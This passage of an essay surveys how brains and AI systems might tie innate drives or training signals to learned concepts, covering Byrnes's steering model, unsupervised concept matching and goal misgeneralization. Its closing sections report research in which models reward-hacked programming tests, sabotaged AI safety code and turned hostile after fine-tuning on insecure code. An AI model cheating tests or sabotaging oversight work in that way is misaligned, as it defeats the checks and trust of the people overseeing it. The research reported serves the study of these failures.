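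A more useful objection is that animals regulated hunger and danger long before they had a cortex. A cortex that learns to predict signals from the body will form concepts already linked to those signals. For example, the sight of an armed stranger comes to predict a racing heart. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that this mechanism gives the genome access to abstract concepts.

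Much of this dispute is about what counts as "direct". Turner seems right that the genome can't hardwire a connection to the concept of a friend. But most people come to care about their friends, so some indirect mechanism must make the connection after the concept has formed.

### A wire with one fixed end

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has tried to work out such a mechanism. *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online series on brain-like AI that he revised in January 2026, divides the brain by whether its parts learn from scratch. The parts that do form the Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, amygdala and cerebellum and makes up more than 90% of the human brain. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inherited circuits for things like hunger, vomiting and goosebumps. It also sends rewards and corrections to the Learning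 Subsystem.

Each subsystem does its own sensory processing. Mice run away from a dark shape that expands overhead, because it may be a diving bird. A mouse's visual cortex might learn to detect such shapes, but the genome couldn't connect the neurons that detect them to the circuit for running away, because the location of those neurons depends on what the mouse has learned. An inherited detector in the brainstem can trigger the escape instead.

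Byrnes proposes that the two subsystems communicate through "Thought Assessors". Each is a predictor that receives activity from the learned part of the brain and sends its output to a fixed place in the Steering Subsystem. The genome specifies where the output goes and which signal corrects the predictor, while experience determines which learned patterns activate it.

*Symbol grounding and human social instincts*, a later chapter, illustrates this with goslings, which become attached to an object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. Byrnes suggests these steps:

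1. A simple image processor in the gosling's brain registers something roughly like a mother. Boots and boxes can set it off too.
2. It corrects one predictor, so that whatever the gosling's brain is representing at that moment comes to produce a high output.
3. At the end of the critical period the corrections stop for good, and the predictor keeps its weights.
4. The predictor's output then produces a reward for being near the object, and for planning to get near it.

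A small calculation shows how this avoids the problem of location. Suppose one learned unit is active when the mother is in view, and another is active when grass is in view, which is always. Both start with a weight of 0, and the predictor uses the same rule as the mushroom sorter, with a rate of 0.5. The image processor supplies a target of 1 when the mother is there and 0 when she isn't. The first time she appears, both weights rise to 0.5. When she leaves, the grass unit alone produces an output of 0.5, so its weight falls to 0.25. After four such rounds, the weights are 0.79 for the mother unit and 0.11 for the grass unit, and further rounds bring them closer to 1 and 0. If the two units were swapped in another gosling, the rule would still give the mother unit the larger weight.

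The image processor provides a crude training signal, much like the mover rule that a model used to learn about hands. But Byrnes presents imprinting mainly as an exercise, and says he hasn't read enough of the literature to know whether his account is correct. If the gosling's learned patterns keep changing as it grows up, a predictor that has stopped learning may gradually stop recognizing the mother, while one that keeps learning needs a continuing source of corrections.

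Byrnes suggests that a young child's fear of strangers works without a freeze. Inherited cues indicate that an adult is nearby, which by default frightens the child. The fear corrects the predictors, so the child expects to be afraid the next time. If the stranger stays and plays and nothing bad happens, the child relaxes, which corrects the predictors in the other direction. At a later meeting they predict safety, and the brainstem follows that prediction. The child's learned concept of this person now controls an innate reaction, although the inherited cues indicated only an adult.

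The desire for other people's admiration is harder to explain. Byrnes thinks it is innate, partly because children show it from a very young age, even when admiration brings them no obvious benefit. But if an acquaintance makes a remark about politics that implies you are stupid, no simple cue in how she looks or sounds will reveal the insult.

He thinks the solution involves what he calls transient empathetic simulations. Suppose a predictor has learned when you cringe, for instance at a punch in the stomach. The pattern for a punch in someone else's stomach probably shares some units with the pattern for a punch in yours. If the predictor gives a weight of 0.25 to each of four units in the pattern for your stomach, and the pattern for the other person's contains two of them, it outputs 1 for your stomach and 0.5 for theirs. The Steering Subsystem therefore receives a signal about another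 person's feelings on a line it already uses. An inherited circuit could combine this signal with your own state and with cues that a person is present. Envy, for example, might be a negative reward for being unhappy while the signal indicates that someone else is happy.

A weak cringe could also mean a slight danger to yourself, so the circuit would need a way to tell the two apart. Byrnes's latest version of the theory, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), adds several mechanisms, including supervised learning in the amygdala and brainstem signals that direct attention and change how fast other parts learn. He still calls it a sketch. Rodent studies give some support to the steering half, because they have traced innate social reactions to groups of neurons in the hypothalamus. The evidence for the empathetic half is much weaker. Byrnes relies partly on introspection and partly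 on not being able to think of another mechanism that fits the rest of his model.

### Matching a pattern of relations

An inherited mechanism might also find a concept by its relations to other concepts, which can stay the same even when the concept's location changes. *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (Pickett, Nain and colleagues, 2025) mentions a beaver raised in captivity that built a "dam" of household items inside its owners' home. It had never been taught to build dams, and the house had no branches or mud. If the story is typical, the beaver's drive refers to something like "stackable objects", whatever form they take.

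Pickett and colleagues tested a much simpler case, a network that has to react to the word "fnord", which people in a series of 1970s novels innately fear. They gave the network about two million images of handwritten letters, in the order the letters occur in English Wikipedia, and rearranged the pixels so that it couldn't rely on built-in assumptions about pictures. The network had no information about which letter an image showed, or even which images showed the same letter, but the researchers built in a table of how often each letter follows every other letter. For example, h follows t about 14% of the time.

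A two-letter alphabet shows how a table of which letters can follow which can replace labels. Suppose B always follows A, but either letter can follow B. A learner with this table sees a stream of circles and triangles, where each shape stands for one letter. A triangle always follows a circle, but either shape can follow a triangle, so the learner can work out that the circle must be A without anyone labelling it.

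The network takes an image of a letter and outputs a probability for each of the 26 letters. The table turns these probabilities into a prediction of the next letter, and the network also identifies the next letter from that letter's image. Training makes the two results agree while keeping different images distinguishable, so that the network can't succeed by always giving the same answer. Single training runs usually got stuck on a wrong assignment of letters, so Pickett and colleagues trained 64 networks from different starting points and kept the one with the lowest training error, which they could calculate without labels. They also repeated the experiment with photographs in place of letters, such as apples for "a" and beds for "f".

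| Test (% correct) | Handwritten letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting "fnord" (chance: 50) | 99.9 | 85.5 |
| Detecting 2,000 other words and strings, on average (chance: 50) | 99.1 | 83.7 |
| Naming single images (chance: 3.8) | 82.1 | 23.8 |
| Naming single images after training with labels | 82.3 | 33.4 |

For handwriting, the network identified letters almost as well as a network of the same design trained on labels. A table of single-letter frequencies was not enough, and the better of two methods using it detected "fnord" only 69% of the time. For instance, l and h each make up about 3.67% of the text, so their frequencies can't distinguish them.

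This result matters for the question of hidden detectors because the table describes only how letters relate to one another and can't detect a letter in any image. But the method depends on the learner's world matching the table, and the photographs matched it only because the researchers arranged them in the order of English text. The final detector also uses a built-in figure for how often "fnord" appears in the test.

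Size is another obstacle. A table for 26 letters has 676 entries, but one for 30,000 words has 900 million. Even if the human genome stored nothing else, it would have room for only about seven bits per entry. An inherited pattern of relations would have to be far more compact.

Relations between everyday concepts may be distinctive enough to help a learner match words to pictures. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, represented concepts by what they tend to occur with in text, pictures and sound recordings. Rabbits, for example, occur with grass and foxes in both text and pictures. They scored each proposed matching of words to pictures by how closely the similarities between the words corresponded to the similarities between the matched pictures. A learner could calculate this score without knowing any correct pairs.

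The score helps only if more accurate matchings tend to get higher scores. To check whether they do, Roads and Love sampled up to 10,000 matchings at each level of accuracy, then calculated the correlation between accuracy and score.

| Number of concepts | Correlation between accuracy and score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

Matching gets easier with more concepts, whereas in supervised learning every new concept needs its own labels. With two concepts, there is only one similarity to compare, and it stays the same when the concepts are swapped, so it can't show which matching is correct. More kinds of data also help. For ten concepts, adding sound to text and pictures raised a measure of how well the correct matching outscored the wrong ones from 0.50 to 0.61, where 1 would mean that no wrong matching scored higher. Small sets of words that children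 learn early were easier to match than random sets of the same size.

Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the score by an average of 0.16%, compared with 1.31% for concepts from different groups, such as a pear and a violin. Confusing similar concepts is reasonable if the aim is to learn vocabulary, but these mistakes may matter most for a goal, because a system meant to value friends is more likely to end up valuing something similar, such as flatterers, than something unrelated.

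Roads and Love's main representations of pictures and sounds relied on annotations by people who could already recognise the concepts. A network that had learned from pixels without labels still gave fairly good results. But Roads and Love only showed that the information needed to match concepts is present, and left open how a learner could find the right matching among the roughly 2.7 × 10³² possible for thirty concepts. Jha and colleagues' system for translating between models' representations of text suggests that such searches can succeed, at least when both models represent the same kind of data.

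### Pointing with a few labels

A designer can wait until a network has learned its concepts and then show it examples, an option the genome may lack. Paul Christiano's *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, written when supervised learning still dominated the field, describes the hope that if a system learns much the same concepts as people do, people could use those concepts to tell it what they want, rather than rewarding some approximation.

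Christiano advises researchers not to count on this. If a system learns from human labels to recognise scenes that contain people, he expects it to reproduce the labels more accurately as it improves, including the labeller's mistakes. He sees no good reason to assume that it would instead learn which scenes *really* contain people, and even less reason to assume this for a concept like *good*. He accepts that progress in unsupervised learning should make people more optimistic. He still advises against relying on it because researchers can study existing systems and their feedback, while assumptions about the concepts of future systems tend to be vague and are likely to be wrong.

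John Wentworth was more hopeful in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He suggested that some concepts, such as *tree*, are natural summaries of the world that many different learners will find. If human values are also natural summaries, a system that has learned from a huge amount of unlabelled data may already represent them. Rough labels could then be enough to select the concept, and the system could end up with something better than the labels. Similarly, a network that already has suitable features can outperform a poor teacher.

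Wentworth also recognised that the system may contain a concept of the labelling process itself. Suppose a labeller classifies 95% of mushrooms correctly but calls every edible one with a slimy cap poisonous. With ten labels, there is a 60% chance that all are correct. If they are, "edible" and "what this labeller calls edible" fit the labels equally well, and which one the learner adopts depends on its inductive bias. With 1,000 labels, about 50 will be wrong, and those will fit only the second concept. More labels of this kind therefore make the learner more likely to settle on the wrong concept. The unsupervised searches for truth in language models had a related problem when a character's opinion fitted the training objective as well as truth did.

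### Running past the coin

Even a detector that makes no mistakes can fail to determine which goal a system learns. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles on the way.

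The program that awarded points detected coins perfectly. The agents went to the right-hand end of the level, even though the program had no detector for it.

One could call this a habit of moving right rather than a goal, but another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments is better evidence of a goal. A simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse still tended to go to the corner. The mazes had different layouts, so it couldn't get there by repeating a fixed series of moves.

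Agents skipped the coin less often when its position varied in more of the training levels, but a few such levels may have little effect. If the coin is away from the usual route in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs to the end and misses those coins still averages 9.9 points out of 10. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, proves that a wrong goal can remain after training that comes close to the best average score, but not after training that comes close to minimising the worst shortfall on any level, which is the full 10 points for the agent above. In their simulations, methods that searched for levels with a large shortfall were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal solution.

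Language models start reinforcement learning with far more concepts than a game-playing agent does, so a reward can strengthen a concept that nobody had in mind. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to reason about harmful goals and cooperate with malicious users. When the researchers had it work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

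When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but it largely stopped behaving badly elsewhere. The reward came from the same tests with either prompt. A plausible explanation is that the reward strengthened whichever concept the model associated with cheating, which was a dishonest or hostile agent when cheating was not permitted and following an unusual request when it was.

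Jan Betley and colleagues found a similar effect of ordinary supervised learning in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. Training didn't have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Answers to questions are weaker evidence of a goal than attempted sabotage, but the experiment again suggests that how the model interpreted the examples affected what it learned from them.

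*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) traced part of this effect to a specific internal pattern. The pattern also responded to text about morally questionable characters, so the model had probably learned it from ordinary text. Training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed the bad behaviour. This supports Wentworth's idea that a small amount of data can select a concept the model already has. It also shows the risk, because the first set of examples had selected a concept that nobody writing a program's tests or labelling its code would have chosen as a goal.

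A learner therefore won't necessarily pursue what a supplied detector detects, and it can form a goal without one. The mouse's reward contained no detector for corners, and the programming tests contained none for hostility. In each case, several goals could have produced the behaviour that training favoured, and the learner's existing concepts and biases influenced which of them it acquired.
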